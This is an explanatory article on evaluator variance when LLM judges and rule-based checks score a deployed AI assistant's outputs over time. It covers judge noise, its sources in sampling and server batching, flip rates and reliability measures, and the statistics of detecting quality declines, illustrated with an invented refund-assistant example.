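# Evaluator variance in monitoring AI systems: language-model judges and rule-based evaluators

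## Scoring AI outputs in production and watching the scores over time

Evaluator variance is all the variation in an AI system's scores that comes from whatever does the scoring rather than from the outputs. It became a practical problem once companies put large language models (programs that learn from text to write replies to a prompt) in front of customers and wanted to know each week whether they still worked well. Because reading every conversation takes too many people, many teams have a second language model grade the first one's replies, and they track the average grade on a chart. If the average falls, someone investigates. This works only if a lower average means lower quality, but the average can also change because of the grading model.

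Scoring AI outputs in production is common but far from universal. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* surveyed 1,340 professionals in late 2025 about agents, meaning language models that can call other software as well as write text. Some 57% had agents in production, and customer service was the most common main use. About 53% used language models as graders, 60% used human review, and 37% scored live traffic. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found similar figures in a much smaller group. Of 31 practitioners with deployed agents, 74% relied on people to check outputs, 52% on a language model and 42% on coded rules (they could name several). These percentages are rough, because LangChain sells tools for this work and Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own networks.

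### The monitoring pipeline

Suppose an online shop has a customer-support assistant that handles refunds. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the assistant checks the customer's identity, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, issues a refund if the policy allows it and sends a confirmation. It may refund up to $100 on its own, and staff handle larger claims. It handles 2,000 conversations a day. The shop and its figures are invented, but the task follows a worked example in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents. The assistant is the monitored system, meaning the deployed AI system whose outputs the shop scores over time.

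The pipeline begins with a log of each conversation, which records the messages, the assistant's calls to other software ("tool calls"), and the results of those calls. Anthropic distinguishes this transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. A good log covers both, because an assistant can write that a refund is on its way when the payment system has no record of one.

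Next the shop draws a sample, mostly to save money. Langfuse's *LLM-as-a-Judge*, the documentation of a monitoring platform, puts the cost of a typical model-graded assessment at one to ten cents, so scoring all 2,000 conversations would cost $20 to $200 a day. AWS's *Create online evaluation*, the instructions for a similar service from Amazon's cloud business, gives a default sampling rate of 10% of sessions. Customers can also add filters, for example to select one kind of session. At 10%, the shop scores 200 conversations a day. Each goes to one or more evaluators, and each evaluator returns a score.

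A single score isn't very informative, so the dashboard shows a rolling average, which is the mean of the scores from the last few hours, days or weeks, updated as new ones arrive. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls* gives the example of an alert when politeness scores drop by more than 10% over eight hours. *Set up and monitor online evaluation*, from the dashboard maker Grafana, describes an alert when fewer than 90% of evaluations pass and a target for the pass rate over a rolling 28 days. The shop's sample contains about 67 scored conversations in eight hours and 5,600 in 28 days. The eight-hour average responds to changes the same day but fluctuates a lot, while the 28-day average is steady enough that one bad day barely changes it.

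Finally, an alert goes to whoever is on call. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes this arrangement and points out that it relies on the assumption that the grader's standard stays the same over time. Nothing in the pipeline checks that assumption. Anthropic lists noisy signals and a lack of ground truth among the drawbacks of production monitoring. Nobody has written down the correct scores for yesterday's conversations, so the team has nothing to compare the grades with unless it pays people to produce those scores.

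### What an LLM judge receives and returns

An LLM judge is a language model that a team prompts to score, label or compare another system's outputs. Langfuse describes the judge's prompt as containing the criteria, the customer's request, the reply to be graded and sometimes a reference answer. The short sample prompt in Grafana's instructions contains the user's latest message, the agent's response and an instruction to rate the response from 1 to 5, considering accuracy, helpfulness and clarity. For the refund assistant, a team would write more specific criteria, such as whether the reply acknowledged the customer's frustration and explained the decision clearly.

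What comes back is usually a verdict with a few sentences of reasoning. The verdict can be a number, a label such as "partially correct", or a plain yes or no. In Grafana's system the judge never decides directly whether a reply passes. The team sets a threshold, and the software turns the number into a pass or a fail. (This is worth remembering when a pass rate jumps: moving the threshold from 4 to 3 changes the chart at once, with the same assistant and the same judge.)

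A judge can also compare two replies and pick the better one. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, an older review of about two dozen papers, recommends such comparisons for subjective qualities like tone because they tend to give steadier results than scores. But a live conversation normally has only one reply to each message and no reference answer, so production monitors mostly score each reply by itself.

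Before LLM judges, automatic scoring of free text relied on word-overlap metrics. The best known, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and short phrases an output shares with a reference text. They work tolerably when there is roughly one right way to say something, but good customer support replies can be worded in many ways. "We have sent $40 back to your card" and "You'll see the money in your account by Friday" can both be good replies, yet they share almost no words. Adding "not" to the first reverses its meaning but leaves its overlap with the original almost perfect.

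Early judges were only modestly good. In one test on summaries, described in the same review, gpt-3.5-turbo's scores correlated with those of human experts at 0.3 to 0.6. That was better than ROUGE but below the 0.8 to 0.9 correlation between an individual expert and the experts' average. Judges have improved since. Langfuse now puts agreement between strong judges and people at 80–90% on many quality dimensions, about as high as agreement among people, though it doesn't cite the research behind the figure.

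Teams also adopted judges because they are cheaper and faster than people. A person who knows the refund policy might get through a few dozen transcripts in a day, while a judge gets through thousands. Judges now do much of the routine reading, but people still review some of the outputs. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 development teams, and every team that used an LLM judge also used human review. Two of these teams had the judge rate its confidence in each response, sent the low-confidence responses to experts, and spot-checked a random share of the rest.

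### What a rule-based evaluator does

A rule-based evaluator is a program that scores an output or a log by fixed coded checks, with no call to a language model. AWS's *Custom code-based evaluator* presents it as a direct substitute for a judge: the team supplies its own function, and the service runs that function on the logged conversations. For the refund assistant, three small rules might be:

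- Valid format. The assistant has to file a structured record with an order number, a reason code and an amount. The rule fails the conversation if a field is missing or the amount isn't a number.
- Required tool call. If the log contains a refund, it must also contain a call to the identity check.
- Refund within the policy limit. The amount in the refund call must be $100 or less.

None of these needs judgment at the moment of scoring, because someone exercised it earlier, when writing the rule. An evaluator only records what the assistant did, but the same condition can also be used to block an action beforehand. For example, AWS shows a policy that refuses a refund call unless the amount is under $200.

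A conversation can pass all three rules and still be rude, confusing or wrong about the policy. Pan and colleagues heard this from interviewees in customer support, HR and compliance, whose work called for expertise that checks on form can't capture. The researchers suggest this is why rules were less common than judges in their survey. In Anthropic's refund example, code checks the tool calls, the amount and the final state of the ticket, and a judge scores the same conversation for empathy and clarity.

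### What goes into one score

Suppose the judge gives a refund conversation a 4. It is tempting to read that as a measurement of the assistant, but several things have gone into the number:

observed score = true quality + response variation + run-to-run noise + the judge's leaning

True quality here means the average score that careful reviewers, using the shop's own criteria, would give the replies that the assistant tends to produce for such a request. Any one reply may be better or worse than that because of response variation: a language model can answer the same request differently each time. Run-to-run noise comes from the judge, which may give the identical reply a different score when it runs again under the same settings. If the judge is consistently harsher or more generous than the reviewers, that leaning remains after averaging over many repeats and is usually called bias.

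Response variation comes from the assistant. Customers experience it, and both rule-based evaluators and judges record it. Evaluator variance consists of the run-to-run noise, leaning and differences between judges that come from the evaluators themselves.

A daily average also depends on which customers wrote in and which of them were sampled. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this "data noise" from "prediction noise", the change in a model's answer when someone asks the same question again, and shows that the two variances add up to the total variance. A researcher can measure prediction noise on a test set by repeating the questions, but a customer in production asks only once, so the daily average combines both kinds of noise.

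*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) splits a score into parts for the system, the item (here, the customer's request), the judge, every combination of these, and a remainder that differs between repeated runs. The combinations matter because a judge may be fair on average yet favour one assistant's style. With a single run per output, nobody can separate the remainder from the part specific to that combination of system, item and judge, so the paper's design scores everything three times. If a monitor calls the judge only once per conversation, the team therefore cannot estimate the judge's noise from the chart.

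### Errors that mask a change and errors that imitate one

For monitoring, the size of an error matters less than what it correlates with. Run-to-run noise is unrelated to the date or the content of the replies. It makes the plotted scores jagged, which can obscure a small real decline and occasionally produces a dip when nothing has changed. Averaging over more conversations reduces this noise.

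A constant bias causes even less trouble when comparing one day with another. If the judge scores everything 0.3 points too low on both Monday and Friday, subtracting one day's score from the other removes the error. This stops working when the bias changes. The table uses invented numbers on a 1-to-5 scale, and each entry gives Monday's value, then Friday's.

| What happened | True quality | Judge's leaning | Average on the dashboard |
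| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant got worse, judge stayed the same | 4.2 → 4.0 | −0.3 → −0.3 | 3.9 → 3.7 |
| Assistant stayed the same, judge got stricter | 4.2 → 4.2 | −0.3 → −0.5 | 3.9 → 3.7 |
| Assistant got worse, judge got more lenient | 4.2 → 4.0 | −0.3 → −0.1 | 3.9 → 3.9 |

The top row shows system drift, a real change over time in the quality or behaviour of the monitored system. The middle row shows judge drift, a change over time in how the judge scores because of a new model version, prompt or setting. The two look identical on the dashboard. In the bottom row, both happen at once and cancel out, so the chart stays flat. This is confounding, where the effect of one cause is mistaken for the effect of another or cancels it. Scoring ten times as many conversations would make the team more certain of the 0.2-point fall, but it wouldn't help them identify the cause.

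A judge's bias also cancels out only when scores are compared over time, not when they are compared with a fixed threshold. If an alert is set for scores below 4.0, the harsh judge in the table would trigger it every day, even though the assistant's true quality is steady at 4.2.

Judge drift can start with a routine settings change. In Langfuse, evaluators use the project's default model unless someone picks another, so updating the default changes every judge that relies on it. When someone edits an evaluator, active rules switch to the new version automatically. AWS locks a custom evaluator while it is running, so anyone who wants to change the prompt has to make a copy. A team can go further by pinning the judge to one named model version, one prompt and one set of decoding settings, which control how random the model's word choices are. Even so, Li stresses that the judge is usually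 a model behind another company's interface, and that its behaviour can change without announcement.

Pinning the judge does not remove a bias that depends on the outputs. A judge might be a little too generous to long replies. If the shop rewrites the assistant's instructions and the replies grow by half without becoming more useful, the average score will rise even though the judge hasn't changed. A change in customers can also move the score. If the judge is harsher on conversations in Portuguese, the average will fall in the month the shop opens in Brazil.

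Li notes that a team may roll back a healthy release if it blames the product for a change in the judge, or dismiss a real decline if it has learned to blame the judge.

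## Why one judge gives the same output different scores

When the online shop's judge scores the broken-kettle conversation twice, it may return a 4 and then a 3. Some of this variation comes from randomness that the team can reduce in the judge's settings. The rest comes from the servers that run the model, and a team that rents its judge from another company usually can't do much about it.

### Random sampling and near-ties

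A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. A token with raw score z gets a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities. As T falls, the most likely token gets a larger share of the probability, and at T = 0 the software always picks that token, which is called greedy decoding.

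If the judge returns only a number, one random draw decides the score. Suppose the model gives "4" a probability of 70% and "3" a probability of 30%. At temperature 1, the kettle conversation will get a 4 on about seven runs in ten. Most judges write reasoning before the verdict, which adds more random draws. One run may begin by noting that the assistant apologized promptly, and another by noting that it didn't say when the money would arrive. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the two runs can reach different verdicts.

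Sampling matters most when two scores are almost equally likely. If "4" has a probability of 50.1% and "3" has 49.9%, the score is close to a coin toss, whereas sampling almost never changes the score if "4" has 99.9%. Greedy decoding picks "4" every time as long as it remains the most likely token, but in a near-tie a shift of only about 0.1 percentage points can put "3" ahead, and such shifts occur between runs.

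### Why temperature zero is not enough

The shifts begin with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates this with a machine that keeps three digits. Adding 1230 and 23.4 should give 1253.4, but the machine stores 1250. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When the company added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

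This explains why the order of addition matters but not why it would change between two runs of the same judge. The calculation that produces a model's next-token probabilities normally has no step whose result depends on which part of the graphics chip finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab argued that it is mostly wrong to attribute the change, as was common, to the chip doing thousands of calculations in parallel and adding up the results in whatever order they finish. It multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on such a chip and got exactly the same answer every time.

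The batch size changes between runs. To save money, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the programs that do the arithmetic divide up the work according to the batch's size. With a large batch, each core of the chip can add up a whole sum by itself. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the program may split one sum across several cores and combine the parts at the end, which changes the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab showed the effect by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The answer for that row changed, even though the other rows are mathematically irrelevant to it.

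So the judge's probabilities depend slightly on how busy the server is. The same request may share its batch with a few others at 3 a.m. and many more at noon. The server is deterministic in that an identical set of requests would produce identical replies, but a customer controls only one of those requests. The programmer Willison (2025) found this argument convincing.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) suggests two possible causes besides batch-dependent rounding. The first is expert routing. Many large models consist partly of separate sub-networks, or "experts", and send each token to only a few of them. If too many tokens are assigned to the same expert, some may go elsewhere, so other customers' requests can affect which experts process the judge's tokens. The second is hardware, since a provider may run one model on several generations of chips, which may round differently.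 Ayyagari presents all three causes as hypotheses because someone who sees only the replies can't tell them apart.

Thinking Machines Lab found a way to fix the batch-size problem. It rewrote the relevant programs to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property it calls batch invariance. The operations that need this change are normalization (which rescales the numbers inside the model), matrix multiplication, and attention (which combines information from different parts of the text). The company released code, and the open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang have since added optional batch-invariant modes.

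Batch invariance slows inference because the fixed order isn't always the fastest. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells code-editing models, cites 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs without batch invariance and a 100% match with it, at an overhead of about 34%. Those are a vendor's headline figures, and the overhead will vary with the model and hardware. A team can choose to accept the slowdown if it hosts the judge itself, using a model with downloadable weights, but the provider decides if the team calls a commercial model over the internet.

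### How often verdicts change

The simplest measure of run-to-run noise is the flip rate, the share of a judge's repeated verdicts on one item that differ from the majority verdict. If a judge passes a conversation on seven of ten runs and fails it on three, the flip rate is 30%.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare pairs of replies to 29 tasks. Each judge compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1. The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but few tasks were near that figure. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on roughly a third of the tasks. Each judge also had a flip rate above 20% on eight tasks. Verdicts flipped mostly on coding, writing and reasoning tasks, while knowledge questions had flip rates below 5%.

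A typical monitor's scores should vary less than this. Both judges are small, older models, and Yagubyan chose pairs of good replies that were hard to separate (their average scores were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10). Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the replies between repeats, so a judge that favours whichever reply it reads first would change its verdict even if its calculations were repeatable. GPT-4o-mini showed signs of this bias.

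The same problem complicates Yagubyan's test at temperature zero, which used ten repeats. The flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, and Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers. But one task still had a flip rate of 50%, which is about what a judge would produce by always choosing the first reply in a shuffled pair. If the pairs were still shuffled in this test, some of the remaining flips came from the order of the replies.

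### The intraclass correlation

In Yagubyan's other experiment, which is closer to production monitoring, the judges scored each reply by itself on a scale of 1 to 10, again 50 times, so order couldn't affect the scores. Of all the variance in the scores, 55.3% came from differences between tasks and 44.7% from re-running the judge. The standard deviation of the re-run noise was about 0.6 points, which puts a 95% margin of roughly ±1.2 points around any single score. If one reply gets an 8 and another gets a 9, from one run each, that is therefore weak evidence that the second is better.

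The intraclass correlation, or ICC, expresses this split as one number:

ICC = variance between outputs / (variance between outputs + variance from re-running the judge)

An ICC of 1 means re-running the judge never changes a score, and an ICC of 0 means the scores differ only through noise. Yagubyan's version also counts it as error if one whole round of scoring comes out higher than another. GPT-4o-mini had an ICC of 0.58 and GPT-4.1-mini had 0.77.

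The ICC depends on how much the outputs differ in quality as well as on the judge. Yagubyan's replies were nearly all good, so the variance between tasks was only about 0.44, compared with 0.36 for the noise. Suppose the shop's conversations range from excellent to terrible, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a variance of 2.25. If the noise stayed the same, it would make up only 14% of the total variance, and the ICC would rise to 0.86. So I wouldn't expect noise to account for 44.7% of the variance in most production systems. The noise's standard deviation of 0.6 points is more likely to carry over, though it too will vary with the judge and the task.

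Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces the noise. In Yagubyan's pairwise data, a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Three runs raised this to about 90% and eleven to 95%. These averages combine easy and hard cases, and for the 15 least stable tasks, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 weren't enough for 95%. If a judge returns one verdict on 60% of runs, a majority of eleven will return that verdict only about three times in four. When a judge is this closely split, recording that the case is close may be more useful than adding votes.

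### Pinned judges at temperature zero

Ayyagari tested four larger judges in a more careful setup, with each judge pinned to one version and the temperature set to zero. Ayyagari re-ran each judge ten times on stored replies from ten models, and the judge compared each reply with a fixed reference reply. The prompts came from two public test sets, Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts).

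Ayyagari instead defines the flip rate as the share of all pairs of runs that disagree about an item, which gives higher numbers. If one of ten runs differs from the rest, the flip rate is 10% by the majority definition but 20% by Ayyagari's, because 9 of the 45 pairs disagree. The table uses Ayyagari's definition.

| Judge | Flip rate on Arena-Hard | Flip rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
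| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

The noise was again concentrated in a minority of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the study's principal judge, changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. Within that group, about 40% of run pairs disagreed. This figure was between 34% and 40% for every judge on both test sets, so the judges differed mainly in how many comparisons they changed their verdicts on. We would expect this pattern if near-ties caused most flips, but ambiguous prompts could also produce it.

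Despite these flips, Gemini's rankings were quite stable. The best model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten re-runs, because each ranking combines hundreds of verdicts, so most of the noise cancels out. Below the top, two closely matched Llama models swapped places in four of the ten re-runs. The Sonnet judges were less consistent. On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in more than half of the run pairs, although its top model never changed.

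Ayyagari also had the judges score replies individually on a set of conversation tasks called MT-Bench, and measured how often two runs disagreed about which of two models had scored higher on an item, or whether they had tied. This rate ranged from 0.74% for Haiku to 14.71% for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 was steadier than Sonnet 4.5 on Arena-Hard but less steady on MT-Bench. A team therefore can't assume that a judge's published flip rate holds for refund conversations, and has to re-run the judge on its own logs.

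The comparison between judges has two limitations. All four ran on a single cloud platform, so some of the gap between Haiku and the others may come from how the platform serves each model. Gemini also ran with the smallest reasoning allowance the platform permits, and a larger one could have made its scores more or less stable. Neither limitation affects the basic finding that some noise remains after pinning a judge and setting its temperature to zero.

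### Low self-agreement and stable averages

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found much lower consistency in three open-weight judges: Llama 3.1 70B, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-32B. They ran each judge three times at a temperature of 0.6, a recommended default, and measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and researchers often want at least 0.8.

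No judge reached that level on either of two main tasks. For labeling summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama, 0.63 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Qwen. For comparing two conversations, the values were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even Qwen gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of these comparisons. These models are now old, and the newer ones did better than Llama. Like the ICC, alpha can be low even when a judge repeats itself most of the time, because chance agreement is high when nearly all items deserve the same label.

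Haldar and Hockenmaier then switched sampling off, which is called greedy decoding, and reported that this made the judges less accurate. I don't think their data show much of a loss. Agreement with human labels on the summaries fell from 59.1% to 58.4% for Llama, from 69.8% to 69.3% for DeepSeek and from 79.4% to 79.2% for Qwen, and none of these drops is larger than the standard deviation between sampled runs. Voting had a clearer effect. The majority of three sampled runs scored 61.4%, 72.3% and 80.6%, which is 1.2 to 2.5 points better than a single run. Greedy decoding makes a judge's answer repeatable, but it prevents a team from improving accuracy by combining several different runs.

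Other work has found very little noise in average scores. In *MTMCS-Bench*, a safety test for models that handle both images and text, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same replies from 1 to 5 three times. The standard deviation of the average score across runs was below 0.03 for models such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B, and at most about 0.07 for the other models shown. Individual scores could still have varied more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average. The results are therefore compatible with Ayyagari's, where individual verdicts flipped but the top of Gemini's ranking stayed the same.

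### How caching can make noise read as zero

A team can measure its judge's noise by scoring a few hundred stored conversations several times and comparing the results. But the test can fail unnoticed if something between the team and the model stores replies. Many companies send their requests through a gateway, a program that handles access, billing and logging for several model providers. Some gateways save money with response caching, which means they answer a repeated request with the stored reply instead of calling the model again. Since a repeat test sends identical requests, a caching gateway can return the first score every time and hide the judge's noise.

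*Ask Which, Not How Good* describes how stored replies were returned in place of new ones during its own data collection. At first, 99.8% of the repeated judgments were identical to the byte, so the estimate of run-to-run noise was zero. The log of response identifiers revealed the problem, because only a fresh reply gets a new identifier. Without that log, the judges would have seemed perfectly consistent.

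Partial caching is harder to spot. Ayyagari didn't disable caching, and argues that the flips show that not every reply came from a cache, though some may have. The flip rates in that study are therefore lower bounds, and Haiku's tiny rate could partly reflect more frequent caching. The best solution is to turn off response caching for the test. If that isn't possible, a team can make each request unique by adding a meaningless code, but this changes the prompt slightly, so the test also measures some sensitivity to wording.

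A monitor's live conversations are nearly all unique, so the cache rarely has a stored reply for them and the judge runs afresh each time. A team that tests the judge on repeated inputs would get cached replies and measure no noise, but the scores on its dashboard would still vary a lot.

### A deterministic judge is still not a rule

Suppose the shop removes run-to-run noise by hosting an open-weight judge on fixed hardware, using greedy decoding and switching on batch-invariant arithmetic. The judge now gives the same conversation the same score every time, with a flip rate of 0 and an ICC of 1. It is deterministic, as a rule-based evaluator normally is, but that doesn't show that the two are equally dependable.

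A deterministic judge can still give different scores to two messages that mean the same thing, because determinism guarantees the same score only for identical inputs. If the assistant writes "We've sent $40 back to your card" instead of "We have sent $40 back to your card", the judge receives different tokens and calculates slightly different probabilities. When two scores are almost equally likely, that difference can change a 4 to a 3. A rule-based evaluator that checks whether a refund is $100 or less gives both conversations the same result, because it reads the amount in the refund call and ignores the message.

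Yagubyan tested how much the wording of a judge's instructions matters by writing two prompts with the same meaning and trying both on ten tasks with each of two judges. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. Each majority came from 20 noisy runs, so a few close cases might have changed without any rewording, and 25% is probably too high an estimate of the effect of wording alone.

Making a judge deterministic therefore keeps the arbitrary part of each score the same across reruns but does not remove it. It is like tossing a coin once for each close conversation and recording the result. New conversations get new tosses, so the arbitrary part still adds variation between conversations' scores.

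Rules can react to trivial wording as well. A rule that searches a message for "$40" will miss "40 dollars". But the team can read the rule's code and work out which changes will affect the result, and nobody can do that with the billions of numbers inside a language model. To measure a judge's sensitivity to wording, the team has to reword some conversations in ways that shouldn't matter, score them again, and count how many scores change. Re-running a deterministic judge on the original conversations won't reveal this sensitivity, because it will give the same scores each time.

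## How run-to-run noise limits the changes a monitor can detect

Run-to-run noise mostly cancels out in a daily average. The part that doesn't cancel limits how small a decline the online shop can notice in its refund assistant.

### The standard error of a daily average

Suppose the judge scores n conversations a day, r times each. Scores would differ between conversations even without noise, because some requests are harder than others and the assistant's reply to a given request varies. Call this variance between conversations V. The judge's scores for the same conversation also vary from run to run, with variance J.

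The two variances add up, so a single score has a variance of V + J. Averaging r runs divides J by r but leaves V unchanged, since all the runs read the same conversation. Averaging over n unrelated conversations then divides the whole sum by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the daily average and the average the shop would get from unlimited conversations:

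standard error = √((V + J/r) / n)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same formula for tests in which a model answers each question several times. The algebra is identical when a judge scores each conversation several times.

Suppose the shop scores 100 of the refund assistant's conversations a day. Let J be 0.36, the square of the 0.6-point noise that Yagubyan measured on a 10-point scale, and let V be 1.0, meaning conversations typically differ from the average by about a point. A noise-free judge would give a standard error of √(1.0/100), or 0.100. One run per conversation with the noisy judge gives √(1.36/100), or 0.117. The shop would need to score 136 conversations with the noisy judge to match the precision of a noise-free judge on 100.

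The formula treats conversations as unrelated, but they often aren't. If a bad batch of kettles brings in thirty similar complaints, the shop learns less from them than from thirty complaints about separate problems. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping roughly tripled the standard error. The formula also leaves out errors shared by all scores from one judge. More data doesn't reduce those errors, and *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out that extra tasks only make a biased estimate more precise.

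### The minimum detectable change

The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that a monitor will reliably distinguish from noise. A common standard for "reliably" is a 5% test with 80% power. This means that the team wrongly reports a change in 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed, and catches a real change of the stated size four times out of five. These two requirements add 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. Both days' averages are uncertain, so the difference between them has a standard error √2 times as large as that of one day:

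minimum detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × √2 × standard error ≈ 3.96 × standard error

For the refund assistant, this detection limit is 0.40 points with a noise-free judge and 0.46 with the noisy one. Most of the limit therefore comes from variation among the conversations, not the judge. Even with a perfectly repeatable judge, the monitor would usually miss a 0.2-point fall from one day to the next.

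To detect a fall of that size, the shop has to compare longer periods, with 534 conversations in each, or a little over five days' worth. With a noise-free judge, it would need 393, or about four days' worth.

### Control charts with measurement error

Teams usually watch a series of averages rather than compare two chosen days, and they want an alarm when an average is too low. Factories have used control charts for this since the 1920s. A control chart plots the average of each sample against two limits, usually three standard errors above and below the normal level. If nothing has changed, an average falls outside the limits about once in 370 samples. Designers still aim for this rate, for example in the simulations in *A New p-Control Chart with Measurement Error Correction* (2022).

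Now suppose the shop calculates its limits from the noise-free standard error of 0.100 and puts them 0.30 points either side of the normal level. The real standard error is 0.117, so the limits are only 2.57 standard errors away. The chance of a false alarm rises from 0.27% to 1.01% a day, and false alarms come about every 99 days instead of every 370. (This assumes one check a day. A team that checks after every new score will get more.)

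A team can set a monitor's limits too narrow if it estimates the spread from human scores, or from a trial that averaged many judge runs on each conversation, because both understate the noise in a single judge run. The spread of ordinary single-run scores already includes that noise, so limits based on it are wide enough.

Widening the limits to 0.35 points brings false alarms back to one in 370 days, but the chart then takes longer to detect real declines. If the assistant's average falls by 0.2 points and stays there, the chart will take about ten days on average to raise an alarm, compared with six with a noise-free judge.

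Statisticians have studied this problem at length for physical measurements. Jiang and Yang (2026) summarize the standard result in *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle*. If the standard deviation of measurement noise is τ times that of the process, and the factory measures each item r times, every shift looks smaller by a factor of √(1 + τ²/r) relative to the spread of the data. In the refund example τ is 0.6, so with one run per conversation a decline looks 14% smaller. They credit Linna and Woodall with showing that measurement error makes a chart less able to detect shifts and that repeated measurements can partly restore this ability. However, most of this literature assumes that the size of the error is known, and repeated measurements don't remove a drift that affects all the readings.

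Factories estimate an instrument's error with a repeatability and reproducibility study, in which several operators each measure the same parts several times. Repeatability is the variance among one operator's measurements of the same part. Reproducibility is the variance due to differences between operators, who may read higher or lower than one another on all parts or only on some. For an LLM judge, the conversations are the parts, each combination of judge model and prompt is an operator, and J is the repeatability.

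Jiang and Yang also list several ways to express the result as one number, including the number of distinct categories, which is 1.41 times the standard deviation between parts divided by the instrument's standard deviation, rounded down. For the refund judge it is 1.41 × 1.0/0.6 = 2.35, which rounds down to 2. A single score can therefore sort conversations into only about two groups, even though the scale has ten points. The 0.6 covers only repeatability, and including differences between judges would lower the ratio.

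### More conversations or more re-runs

The shop can reduce the standard error by running the judge several times on each conversation or by scoring more conversations. The table compares these plans for one day. The last column gives the average time a control chart with correct limits takes to signal a lasting 0.2-point fall.

| Plan | Judge calls | Standard error | Minimum detectable change | Average wait |
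| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 conversations, noise-free judge | 100 | 0.100 | 0.40 | 6.3 days |
| 100 conversations, one run each | 100 | 0.117 | 0.46 | 10.1 days |
| 100 conversations, five runs each | 500 | 0.104 | 0.41 | 7.0 days |
| 500 conversations, one run each | 500 | 0.052 | 0.21 | 1.3 days |

Five runs per conversation remove most of the run-to-run noise, but more runs can't bring the standard error below the 0.100 that comes from the conversations. The shop would halve the standard error by using the same 500 calls on 500 conversations, one call each, which is easy with 2,000 conversations a day to choose from.

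The same holds for any values of V and J. With a budget of B judge calls, the shop can score B/r conversations r times each, and the variance of the average is (rV + J)/B. The variance grows with r, so one run per conversation is always best when judge calls are the only cost. Re-runs become worthwhile when conversations are expensive to obtain, such as when an expert has to label each one. With the refund figures, two runs per conversation are better than one only if obtaining an extra conversation costs more than about 5.6 times as much as a judge call.

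Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested this trade-off on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. A plan that asked every question three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that used its calls on new questions first, then on reworded prompts when the new questions ran out. The test had no judge, so the repeats averaged out noise in the models' answers, but the same arithmetic applies to noise in a judge's scores.

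Messing also examined a safety test in which three judges scored 141 replies. Scoring each reply once with every combination of three prompts and the three judges cut the standard error by 49% compared with one prompt and one judge, at nine times the cost. A design with five prompts and eight repeats cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the cost. Re-run noise was large for individual replies but made up less than 0.5% of the variance of the overall average, partly because the full design averaged over many calls and partly because the judges disagreed so much. In the refund example, noise makes up 26% of the variance of the daily average however many conversations the shop scores, because scoring more conversations reduces the variance from noise and from differences between conversations in the same proportion.

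The same can be true of physical measurements. *Effect of the measurement errors on one-sided Synthetic-RZ control charts* (2026) found that, for charts that track the ratio of two quantities, measuring each item several times did little to offset measurement error, while a larger sample helped considerably.

Setting the judge's temperature to zero removes J, but it may not reduce the standard error of a pass rate. An example from Miller applies equally well to a judge. Suppose the judge's chances of passing different conversations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With sampling, V is 1/12 and J is 1/6, which add up to 1/4. At temperature zero, the judge passes every conversation whose chance was above one half and fails the rest. J falls to 0 but V rises to 1/4, so the total and the standard error stay the same. The average pass rate can also shift if the chances aren't symmetric around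 one half.

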